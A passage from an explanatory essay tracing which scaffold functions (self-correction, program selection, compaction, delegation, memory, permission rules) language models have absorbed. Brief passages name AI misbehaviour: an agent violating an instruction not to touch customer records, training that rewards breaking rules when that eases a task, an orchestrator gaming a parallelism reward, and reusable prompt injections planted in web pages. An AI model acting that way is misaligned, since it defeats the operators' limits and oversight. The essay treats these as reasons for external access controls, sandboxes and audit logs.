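Newer models often improve their answers without outside feedback, a possibility Huang and colleagues left open with the "Yet" in their title. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* The clearest gains came on a logic task called SAT, which asks for true and false values that satisfy a formula. Such values can be very hard to find but are easy to check. Revision raised Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%, and it made very few correct answers wrong. On a broad set of reasoning questions with open answers, Gemini 3 Pro gained only 1.4 points.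 Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a majority vote using the same amount of compute, so part of Huang and colleagues' criticism still applies.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, got more mixed results from 29 open-weight models, including some trained for reasoning. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Zhang expresses the change in accuracy as

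$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

where a is the accuracy of the first answers, r is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. A model that is right 95% of the time and spoils 2% of its correct answers has to fix 38% of its mistakes just to break even. One that is right 40% of the time needs to fix only 1.3%. So a strong model may gain little from a revision loop even if it is good at finding mistakes.

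Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gain on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0%. Its first score is so low for grade-school maths that the second pass may have made up for a poor first prompt, as in the test of Self-Refine.

The 2023 result was therefore correct for the models and prompts of the time, but it no longer holds in general. It still holds best where a model has no good way to check its answer. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also found that newer models were increasingly able to correct themselves, though each further round helped less.

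### o1-ioi and o3 at the programming Olympiad

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) provides the most direct comparison between a hand-built checking scaffold and a model trained to check itself. It uses the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest in which secondary-school students attempt six problems worth 100 points each. Every problem has subtasks, such as the same question with smaller inputs. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts.

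OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 contest, under the same time and submission limits as the students. It had given o1 further reinforcement learning on programming, then built a scaffold around it:

1. The scaffold split each problem into its subtasks and sampled 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model wrote programs that generated random test inputs, and others that checked whether those inputs were valid. The scaffold kept 256 inputs per subtask.
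3. It ran every candidate on these inputs and grouped together the programs that gave identical outputs.
4. It ranked the groups using a learned score for quality and penalties for failed tests. OpenAI had tuned the weights of these penalties on problems from earlier years.
5. It submitted the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask, and moved on to other groups and subtasks in turn.

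o1-ioi scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random choices from the same programs would have averaged 156, so the selection rules were worth 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, the system would have scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360. The model had thus written programs good enough for gold, but the scaffold could not reliably find them.

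OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems. It gave the model each whole problem, sampled 1,024 programs, and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64 points, comfortably above the threshold, without subtask prompts, clustering or tuned penalties.

o3 learned to do part of what o1-ioi's scaffold had done. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, ran both on small random inputs, and compared the outputs. This strategy emerged during reinforcement learning and was not programmed by OpenAI. It serves much of the purpose of the scaffold's test inputs, but the model decides when to use it.

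This is strong evidence for absorption, but OpenAI also trained o3 with much more computation and on more recent data than o1-ioi. Some of the improvement must come from writing better programs in the first place. OpenAI didn't report how o3 would have scored with the old selection rules, or with a single program per problem. A simple rule still chose 50 of o3's 1,024 programs, and the contest's grader then found the best of those 50.

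### Gold medals with outer loops again

Other developers soon went back to elaborate scaffolds. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tested a scaffold called GenCluster with gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released for download. GenCluster sampled 5,000 programs per subtask and grouped them by their outputs, much as o1-ioi's scaffold had. The model then compared programs from different groups in a tournament, two at a time. On the 2025 problems, GenCluster scored 446.75 with 50 submissions per problem, just above the gold threshold of 438.3.

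Random selection from the same programs scored 300.10. Choosing the programs with the longest reasoning, a rule very similar to the one that worked for o3, scored only 277.36. A simple rule that is good enough for one model can evidently fail for another, even one from the same developer. GenCluster's result comes from a single run, which used about 14.6 billion tokens, half of them for the tournament.

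*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) combines training with an outer loop called GenCorrect. In each of five rounds, the scaffold generates up to 200 programs, submits ten that differ from one another, and adds the resulting subtask scores and some of the programs to the next prompt. The models were trained on data that included examples of a stronger model improving an earlier solution, which is the kind of revision the loop requires.

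On the 2025 problems, their smaller model, Nano-CC, scored 130 points with a single answer per problem before the extra training and 291 after it. GenCorrect raised this to 468. Their larger model, Ultra-CC, scored 304 with a single answer per problem and 502 with GenCorrect. They then ran a version of Ultra-CC during the 2026 contest, under the students' time and submission limits but with up to 760 GPUs. It unofficially scored 535.4, while the best student scored 498.27.

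| System | Contest | Programs generated | Score with 50 submissions per problem | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 2024 | 10,000 per subtask | 213 | about 360 |
| o3 | 2024, run afterwards | 1,024 per problem | 395.64 | about 360 |
| gpt-oss-120b with GenCluster | 2025, run afterwards | 5,000 per subtask | 446.75 | 438.3 |
| Nano-CC with GenCorrect | 2025, run afterwards | up to 1,000 per problem | 468 | 438.3 |
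| Ultra-CC with GenCorrect | 2025, run afterwards | up to 1,000 per problem | 502 | 438.3 |
| Ultra-CC, contest version | 2026, live | up to 1,800 per problem | 535.4 | 361.12 |

These systems show that an outer loop can still add a great deal to a model that already checks its own work. This is consistent with the result for o3, which showed that one model could reach gold without elaborate selection rules. GenCorrect also has the advantage of feedback from the contest's grader, which reports how each program did. The loops of 2023 had no such feedback when Huang and colleagues took away the answer key. On problems from another contest, where the grader reports only whether a program passed every test, both models stopped improving sooner.

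## Memory, planning and delegation in long tasks

Rewriting a large program can take thousands of tool calls, and the record of that work may exceed any context window, whereas a contest problem fits easily into one. Such a long task requires decisions about what the model will still see, how to divide the work, and whether to share it among several agents (models that each work in their own loop with tools). In early systems, the builder of the scaffold made all of these decisions. Models now make some of them, but there is less public evidence that developers trained them to do this than that developers trained them to reason or use tools.

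### When the work outgrows the window

Long conversations get expensive well before they reach the context limit, because the scaffold resends the whole conversation at each turn. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the conversation is 400,000 tokens long after 200 turns, but the scaffold has sent about 40 million. Caching makes this cheaper. Anthropic, for example, charges a tenth of the usual input price for tokens it has already processed, provided the start of the prompt hasn't changed. But caching doesn't enlarge the context window, and models tend to lose coherence as the window fills.

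Suppose the model adding up the 400 invoices noticed the refund in row 212 early on, and the conversation is now too long. There are four common ways to continue.

| Method | What the model sees afterwards | How the refund could get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Only the most recent messages | The scaffold deletes the message that mentions it |
| Compaction | A summary and any recent messages that the scaffold keeps | The summary leaves it out |
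| Reset with a handoff file | A fresh window and the file | The file leaves it out |
| Notes on disk | Whatever it chooses to read back | The model never writes it down, or never looks it up |

Truncation requires no judgement from the model. The other methods depend on the quality of what the model writes down, so training the model can improve them.

Anthropic gave several models a folder for notes while they played a Pokémon game. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had only reached the second town. It had written 31 files, including two nearly identical ones on caterpillar Pokémon, and had mostly copied down what characters said. At the same point, Claude Opus 4.6 had won three gym badges. It had 10 files sorted into directories, with notes on tactics and a list of lessons from its own failures. A better model would probably win more badges even with poor notes, but Opus 4.6's notes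 were also better.

Comparing the same model with and without the folder better isolates the folder's effect. On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, the folder raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2%.

### Anthropic's scaffold, part by part

In spring 2023 two programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, gave a model a goal and left the planning to it. As McAteer points out, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. Builders of later scaffolds therefore divided long tasks into pieces themselves.

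In March 2026 Anthropic published an account by its engineer Rajasekaran of a scaffold for building whole applications without human help. The account describes which parts of the scaffold Rajasekaran could remove as new models came out.

Rajasekaran removed the context reset first. An earlier version of the scaffold used Sonnet 4.5, which began wrapping up its work as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction alone didn't fix this, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. The scaffold instead cleared the window and started a fresh agent with a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't wrap up early, so Rajasekaran let one session run through the whole build, with automatic compaction.

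Opus 4.5 had stopped quitting early, so the reset was no longer needed, even though the model hadn't learned to reset itself. Part of a scaffold can become unnecessary in this way without anyone training its function into the model.

The problem can also return. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide to a model from November 2026, warns that the model sometimes stops before the work is done and offers to continue, especially at lower effort settings. Some engineers also still use resets. Wroblewski's *Crazy Agent Scale* (2026) reports on a talk by Clement Pang, who builds Intent, a system for running many agents. In Intent, a long-running agent can pass what it knows to a fresh agent and then "retire" to avoid compaction.

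With Opus 4.5, Rajasekaran's scaffold had three agents:

1. A planner turned a prompt of one to four sentences into a full specification.
2. A generator built the application in "sprints", one feature at a time. Before each sprint, it agreed with an evaluator on what would count as done.
3. The evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and graded it on several criteria. If any grade was too low, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of faults.

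Rajasekaran asked both this scaffold and a single agent to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's version looked reasonable, but its games didn't respond to the controls. In the scaffold, the planner specified 16 features over ten sprints, and the evaluator checked 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The games from the scaffold's version were playable, though the physics was rough in places. The scaffold cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

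Rajasekaran then tried to simplify it. Cutting most of it at once made the results worse and didn't show which parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran began removing one part at a time. During this work Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which didn't need the sprints and built coherently for over two hours without them.

The planner stayed, because without it the generator started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator now checked the work after the build instead of after every sprint. On tasks that Opus 4.6 could handle reliably, the evaluator had become an unnecessary expense, but on harder ones it still found real faults. When the scaffold built a music production program, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. That run took about 4 hours and cost $124.

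| Part of the scaffold | With Sonnet 4.5 | With Opus 4.5 | With Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Essential | Dropped | Not used |
| Building one feature at a time | Used | Used, as sprints | Dropped |
| Planner | Task list from a detailed specification by the user | Writes the specification | Still needed |
| Separate evaluator | None | After every sprint | After the build, useful for hard tasks |

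This is weak evidence about what the models had learned. Rajasekaran describes only a few runs and was the main judge of their quality. The game maker came from Opus 4.5 and the music program from Opus 4.6, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the sprints. Anthropic also benefits from showing that its newer model needs less help. Its report that the planner and evaluator were still useful is more credible because it goes against that interest.

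### Compaction as a trained skill

Even without resets or sprints, a long run depends on compaction, and some models gain more from it than others. Anthropic tested three models on BrowseComp with the same setup. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% whatever its compaction budget, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The gap is partly due to better searching, but Sonnet 4.5's flat score suggests that it couldn't make use of a longer run, perhaps because its summaries left out information it needed.

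OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max specifically for long tasks. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reports that the model has worked on a task for more than 24 hours, with Codex compacting the session whenever necessary. The Decoder noted that OpenAI gave no details of these workloads.

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the model scored 79.9%, up from its predecessor's 66.3%. It also ran at a higher reasoning effort and had other new training, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the gain came from compaction. Compaction can matter a great deal even when it is only added to the scaffold. McAteer reports that compaction and retained reasoning together nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

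OpenAI hasn't published its training method, but a developer could use the same kind of reinforcement learning that teaches models to search. The summary would count as part of the model's output. After the model writes it, the software would delete the older messages and let the model continue. The reward would depend on the final result. In the invoice task, attempts whose summaries mention the refund in row 212 would reach the correct total more often, so training would make such summaries more likely.

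Compaction is hard to train because a run with ten compactions gets only one reward, and a lost detail may not matter until hours later. Even late in training, the model that saved notes to files in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* used them in only about a fifth of its attempts.

### How Moonshot trained a model to delegate

A model can also keep its context window from filling by giving part of the work to a subagent, a second agent that starts with its own window and returns only its result. Anthropic found that letting Opus 4.6 start subagents improved its BrowseComp result by 2.8% over its best single-agent runs.

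*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes how to train delegation directly. The main agent, or orchestrator, has tools for creating subagents and giving them tasks. According to the company's announcement of the model, the orchestrator can run up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps without predefined roles or a predefined workflow.

Only the orchestrator learns during this training. The subagents are earlier versions of the model with fixed weights, and the training treats their replies like the output of any other tool. Moonshot kept the subagents fixed because the final answer doesn't show how well each of them worked, so training every agent on the same reward would have strengthened some bad work and penalised some good work. To save computation, Moonshot began with small subagents and moved to larger ones later.

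The reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term measures how well the system did the task. Training on this term alone tends to produce an orchestrator that does everything itself, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". The first term therefore rewards starting subagents. An orchestrator could exploit this by starting many subagents that do nothing useful, so the second term rewards completed subtasks. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so only the last term remains by the end.

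Moonshot also limits how long the orchestrator can take, using a measure called critical steps:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big)$$

The number of critical steps in a stage is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the task is to look up 60 companies, at one step each. A single agent needs 60 steps. If the orchestrator uses one step to divide the companies equally among three subagents, the stage takes 1 + 20 = 21 critical steps. If it divides them into groups of 50, 5 and 5, the stage takes 51. Adding ten idle subagents wouldn't lower either number.

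The training tasks included wide searches and large batches of downloads, which a single agent could hardly finish within its limits. The prompts never included instructions to work in parallel. The model's accuracy and its use of parallel subagents both increased during training, although the reward directly encouraged the use of parallel subagents early on.

On wide searches, the swarm answered up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines the share of correct items it found with the share of its items that were correct, was 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for the single agent. These differences measure the benefit of the whole swarm, and an untrained orchestrator with the same tools might have achieved some of it.

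Training a model to delegate doesn't guarantee that it delegates efficiently. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but its time savings were no greater than those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. According to the benchmark, this is because an orchestrator also has to avoid waiting and repeated work.

Public evidence of this kind of training is scarce. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found only one industrial system, Kimi K2.5, whose developer had explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. The survey counts Claude Code's subagents as a scaffold feature because their existence is not evidence of how Anthropic trained the model.

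*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator to divide maths problems among three models with 20 to 30 billion parameters each. The orchestrator first learned to imitate 4,470 successful transcripts from a larger model, then trained on 3,742 problems with reinforcement learning. Dividing up work may therefore not require the strongest model in the team.

### How far agent teams organise themselves

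In September 2026, teams of Anthropic's agents wrote the first complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem holds that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on and showed which were ready to work on. Anthropic combined this platform with a scaffold based on Claude Code, and a researcher directed the agents.

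*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run without Prove2Me or the researcher. The agents had general tools, including a command line, a file editor, a shared code repository and an ordinary database.

| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
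| Coordination | Prove2Me and a researcher | A lead agent and a shared database |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About a seventh of that |

People still decided part of the organisation. Anthropic made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers, and told the lead to split up the problem and assign the pieces. It also supplied a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas from the September proof. During the run, the scaffold sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going.

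Within that structure, the agents chose how to prove each statement and how to divide the work further. They used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record what they had finished. Martin calls this a toy experiment, and a team starting from the theorem alone would have had far more planning to do. The model was newer and the team much larger, so we can't tell from the table how much the agents' own organisation contributed. Still, the agents kept track of a very large project with only a general database, which the September agents had failed to do before they got a specialised platform.

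The hierarchy may have helped a lot. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate well when one can use another like a tool, with a defined request and result. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in four simulated settings where users shared a resource, such as a budget or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped the agents that shared a budget.

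The rest of the scaffold matters too. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had a swarm of agents rebuild the SQLite database, with some planning the work and others carrying out pieces of it. Using the model Grok 4.5, the redesigned swarm reached 80% in four hours. Cursor had to pause its old swarm before the second hour because it had got out of control.

Models also misjudge when to delegate. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that the lead agent may sit idle while its subagents work, and the Fable 5.2 guide warns that the newer model may start more subagents than a task needs.

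People who design scaffolds make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advised companies on when to merge subagents back into a single agent. In *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab*, a German summary of that advice, Cornelißen (2026) explains that every handoff between agents loses some detail because it is a summary. In Anthropic's customer projects, a single agent that loaded knowledge and tools as needed often did better than a team. One unnamed customer measured the single agent as about twice as fast.

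## Functions that have stayed outside the weights, and why

Companies can merge their subagents into one agent once the model can handle the work undivided. Other parts of a scaffold have stayed useful through several model generations. A search loop can do more computation than the model does in its own answer, and a database holds facts that the weights lack. A permission rule has to hold even when the model makes a mistake, and some procedures change too often to be worth training into the model.

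### Students that fall short of the search they copy

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested how much of a search a model can absorb by copying it. They trained a tiny model on correct solutions and put it in a search scaffold. They used the model and scaffold together as a teacher, recorded its searches, trained a student model on the records and tested the student without the scaffold.

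In one task, the model had to write 64 brackets of four types so that every opening bracket had a matching closing bracket in the right order. In another, it had to solve Sokoban puzzles on a five-by-five grid with one box.

One search method, VGB, takes back bad steps. The model proposes a step, and a verifier estimates the model's chance of finishing correctly before and after it. The scaffold then undoes the step with probability

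$$p_{\text{undo}} = \max\Big(\varepsilon,\; 1 - \frac{V_{\text{after}}}{V_{\text{before}}}\Big)$$

where V is the estimated chance of success and ε is a small minimum. If a push lowers the chance of solving a puzzle from 60% to 15%, the scaffold undoes it 75% of the time. The other method, A*, keeps a list of positions and always explores the one with the lowest sum of moves so far and distance left for the box. The model's only job is to pick the two likeliest moves from each position.

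With A*, the teacher solved 99% of puzzles like those it was trained on and 98% of a set with mostly longer solutions. Students the same size as the model inside the teacher solved far fewer than the teacher did. Students trained only on the records did worse than the original model on its own, while those that started from the original model ended up about as good as it had been. Twenty times as many records barely helped, and longer training added only a few points.

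Larger models and longer chains of thought both helped. Larger students got closer to the A* teacher and overtook the VGB one. In the chain-of-thought test, a model had to simplify an arithmetic expression with 20 operators, one step at a time. The scaffold drew 16 candidates for each step, and a perfect checker rejected the wrong ones. A model that had learned to write only the first few steps before answering was far less accurate on its own than in the scaffold, but one that had learned to write 19 or all 20 steps was as accurate on its own as in the scaffold.

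Gai and colleagues then tried competition maths with Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their scaffold had the model write many solutions, then write a new solution from each small group, repeating this until one remained. With groups of four and three rounds of merging, the scaffold made 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85 calls and raised accuracy from about 31% to 43.6%. Student models that wrote out the whole process in one go levelled off near 36%, keeping roughly two-fifths of the gain. Students kept most of the gain when the scaffold made only a few calls.

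Training more of the small model's weights added at most 2.2 points, while a student with 4 billion parameters beat its teacher. The comparison with the teacher is less impressive than it sounds because it appears to use a scaffold with four calls rather than 85, and the larger model would probably have scored higher even without the training. The experiment also ran Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode switched off, which removed a function its developer had already trained into it.

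All the students learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a model to copy the scaffold's steps, and o3 learned its own way of testing programs without reproducing o1-ioi's clustering. So these experiments are better evidence about copying a search than about absorption in general.

Training a model to copy a scaffold can also fail because the records of the scaffold's runs are too long. QED-Nano is a 4-billion-parameter model for writing proofs, and its scaffold raises its score on one benchmark from 40.0% to 56.9%. One run of that scaffold takes about 1.5 million tokens, but the model's context window holds 262,000. Gai and colleagues tried smaller scaffolds with five to seven calls, whose records would have fit or nearly fit, but these gave no clear improvement worth copying. A developer could train on the final proofs alone, as Anthropic did with its revised replies,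 but the training data would then leave out how the search found them.

### Looking up a street and finding a route

Gai and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption, there are searches that a model cannot reproduce if it has a fixed number of layers and a very short chain of thought. Their example is a map of one-way streets between N places, where the task is to decide whether any route leads from a start to a destination. The argument goes like this:

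1. Checking whether a street runs from one place to another is easy, because it means reading one entry in a table. A model can do it in a single pass.
2. A scaffold can build the answer from such checks by breadth-first search. It marks the start, then every place one street away, then every place one street further, until it finds nothing new. For 1,000 places this takes at most a million checks and about 3,000 bits of memory.
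3. A model with a fixed number of layers can compute only what a class of circuits called TC0 can compute. These circuits also have a fixed depth, but they may grow wider with the input and may contain gates that take a majority vote.
4. A short chain of thought doesn't take the model outside this class. With k possible symbols and at most c log₂ n of them, where n is the length of the input, the number of possible chains is

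$$k^{\,c\log_2 n} = n^{\,c\log_2 k}$$

With two symbols, c = 2 and a 1,000-bit input, there are about a million chains. A wide circuit can check them all in parallel, so it needs hardly any extra depth.

5. Finding out whether a route exists is as hard as any problem in a class called NL, which covers what a machine with very little memory can solve if it may guess. If TC0 circuits could do it, they could solve everything in NL. Most complexity theorists believe they can't, but nobody has proved it.

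The theorem assumes a very short chain of thought, in which the model may write only c more symbols each time the input doubles. Real reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and a model that can write enough of them can carry out the breadth-first search in its chain of thought. The theorem also doesn't apply to a model whose number of layers grows with the input.

Making a model wider doesn't get around the theorem, which covers every fixed depth. But the theorem is about getting every map right as maps grow without bound, so a larger model may still handle every map that anyone gives it.

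The theorem also doesn't directly explain the experiments, because the students in them wrote out whole searches, which is much more than a short chain of thought. Larger students improved, which is better evidence that the smaller ones lacked capacity.

This obstacle applies mainly to a copy of the same model that must do the scaffold's work in a short output. A developer's next model usually has more training and can reason at greater length, but the scaffold can be put around that model too. As with AlphaGo Zero's search, improving each call can improve the whole loop, so the scaffold may still be useful even after the new model alone matches the old model with its scaffold.

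### What a frozen model doesn't know

Extra computation can't supply missing information. A model may reason well about what a program should print, but only running the program shows whether the library on a given machine behaves as documented. A retrieval index can hold facts newer than the weights and private records such as a company's payroll. Training a shared model on the payroll would risk exposing it to other users, whereas a database can restrict who sees it.

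Memory is the most disputed case. Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed after release, so only the scaffold can carry anything over from one session to the next. Continual learning would let the model keep improving from its own work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay that the lack of it was a major reason companies got so little ordinary labour out of language models.

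Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for the podcast and rated the models five out of ten at jobs like tidying up transcripts. A new human editor might start out no better, but would notice what worked and improve over the months. Patel compared writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes, which would not teach anyone to play however good the notes became.

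The models did learn within a session. After Patel had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, the models made better suggestions for the next ones. But summaries of the session did a poor job of preserving what they had learned. Claude Code would often undo an optimisation that had taken a lot of work, because the summary had left out the reason for it. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

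In a reply, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that reinforcement learning could work much like human learning on the job. Greenblatt said models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples, but that these are differences of degree and models are improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that ordinary fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably solve the podcast's problems, and that most other tasks had different bottlenecks. This is a good objection to treating Patel's experience as a general limit, because the lack of an easy product for such training doesn't mean models couldn't benefit from it.

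Another possible answer is to fit six months of work into the context window. Patel discusses this in a later Dwarkesh Podcast essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context, so a million tokens would take 320 gigabytes. Its weights hold only about 0.075 bits per token of training text. Newer designs use less memory for context, but Patel argues that learning requires compression, which a growing record of everything that happened doesn't provide.

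The essay suggests on-policy self-distillation as one way to train a session into the weights. This works like context distillation with the session in place of the prompt, except that the student trains on text it wrote itself.

Some products already update their weights from use. Cursor's autocomplete uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn a single thing, which edits users accept. There is far less data on any one company's habits.

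### Twenty facts, one after another

Researchers have tried to write small amounts of new knowledge into weights, with limited success. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new damages what the model learned earlier. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured this forgetting in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* using invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on twenty such facts in sequence, then asked it about the first nineteen.

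| Training for each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement in two formats | 1% |
| Imitating answers written by a model that has the fact in its prompt | 13% |
| Self-distillation on the student's own answers (two versions) | 27% and 31% |
| 24 varied examples, such as rewordings and questions | 46% |

Self-distillation, the method Patel favours, did better than imitating the teacher's answers but worse than plain training on varied examples. The original model answered 91% of questions correctly when the fact was in its prompt, though the grading was more lenient. Keeping the fact in a file is therefore still much more reliable, at least for a small model.

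O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact into the model and then ten more. How well the model could then answer questions about the first fact depended on how the later ten were taught. It answered 44% to 48% correctly when they were taught through varied examples, but about 8% to 9% when they were taught as repeated statements. Changing how the first fact was taught made no clear difference.

Even when the model had forgotten a fact and failed every question about it, it typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to the statement of that fact. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone from the weights.

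The test was harsh in that the training for each fact included no older material. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that include some. In one study it describes, Ibrahim and colleagues continued pretraining models with up to 10 billion parameters on new text mixed with a little of the original, and the models forgot almost nothing. Developers can therefore update a model with a large batch of new text, which is partly how a new release learns about recent events. Small, frequent updates for one user or one company are much harder.

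In a September 2026 discussion with Patel, O'Neill said that supervised training and on-policy distillation cause forgetting after hundreds of small updates, according to 张's Chinese report on the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. Reinforcement learning tends to preserve general abilities because it changes the weights so little, but for the same reason it adds little knowledge. O'Neill also said that Cursor tests an updated version of Composer, its coding model, every five hours and discards it if it hasn't improved.

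Some researchers are more optimistic. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, though he has a commercial interest in the claim, having co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning. The forum post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume. *CLaaS* (2026) stores a system's experiences after release and reuses them for reinforcement learning, so the system learns more from each one. *Learning on the Job* (2026) instead has agents learn from feedback while their weights stay frozen.

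Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still says that current models lack basic learning abilities, and that GPT-6 can solve famous open problems but can't replace a video editor. The new forecast rests on automated AI research producing whatever is missing, not on an existing solution to continual learning. One of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario had made much the same argument in reply to the 2025 essay.

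If that happens, some companies may still prefer frozen weights. A released model goes through benchmarks, security reviews, integration tests and perhaps an outside approval before it is retired. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that all of these apply to one particular set of weights. Updating the weights leaves the company with a model that nobody has tested. Notes in a file can also be wrong, but a person can read them and delete the bad ones.

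### Rules that hold whatever the model does

Approvals and tests provide evidence about what a model usually does, which isn't enough for a permission rule. Suppose a company's agents make ten million tool calls a day, and the model ignores an instruction not to touch customer records once in a million calls. That failure rate is very low, but it still means ten violations a day. If the agents' account has no access to the records and the access control works, there are no violations.

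The average rate also understates the risk when someone plants misleading instructions in a web page or an email. An attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it on every copy of the model. The access control doesn't read the text, so the wording has no effect on it.

Training could even weaken a model's habit of following rules. If the reward depends only on completing the task, and breaking a rule sometimes makes that easier, training will sometimes reward the model for breaking it. A developer can penalise violations during training, but only those that the training environment detects.

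A sandbox applies the same idea to a whole program. Software outside the model can also keep an audit log of every tool call, which doesn't prevent anything but lets people find out later what happened. The model could keep this log itself, but it might then repeat a mistake from its work in the log.

Proof checkers give the strongest assurance. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the proof. The check depends only on the finished text, so the model can find the proof by any method, including guessing. At a rate of one undetected error per million lines, the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would contain about thirteen errors, and any one of them could invalidate it. No human referee would read the whole proof, so without the kernel there would be little reason to believe it.

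Better models needed Anthropic's evaluator agent only for hard tasks, but Lean doesn't become redundant in the same way. Its kernel rejects fewer proofs from better models, but people still need it to know that a particular proof is valid.

These checks cover only what someone has stated exactly. If a definition contains a mistake, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. A sandbox can enforce "write only to this folder", but no one can write down "do nothing the customer would object to" in a form that ordinary software can test. For requests like that, people have to rely on the judgement of the model, or of another model that reviews its actions. Training also helps where a firm rule exists, because a model trained to stay within its permissions wastes less time on actions that the software will block.

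The rules do change. McAteer recalls that Claude Code, released in February 2025, replaced human approval of every change with permission rules. Users could hand over more because the model had become more reliable, but they still decided how much to allow, and software still enforced their decision.

### Procedures that are cheaper to keep in a file

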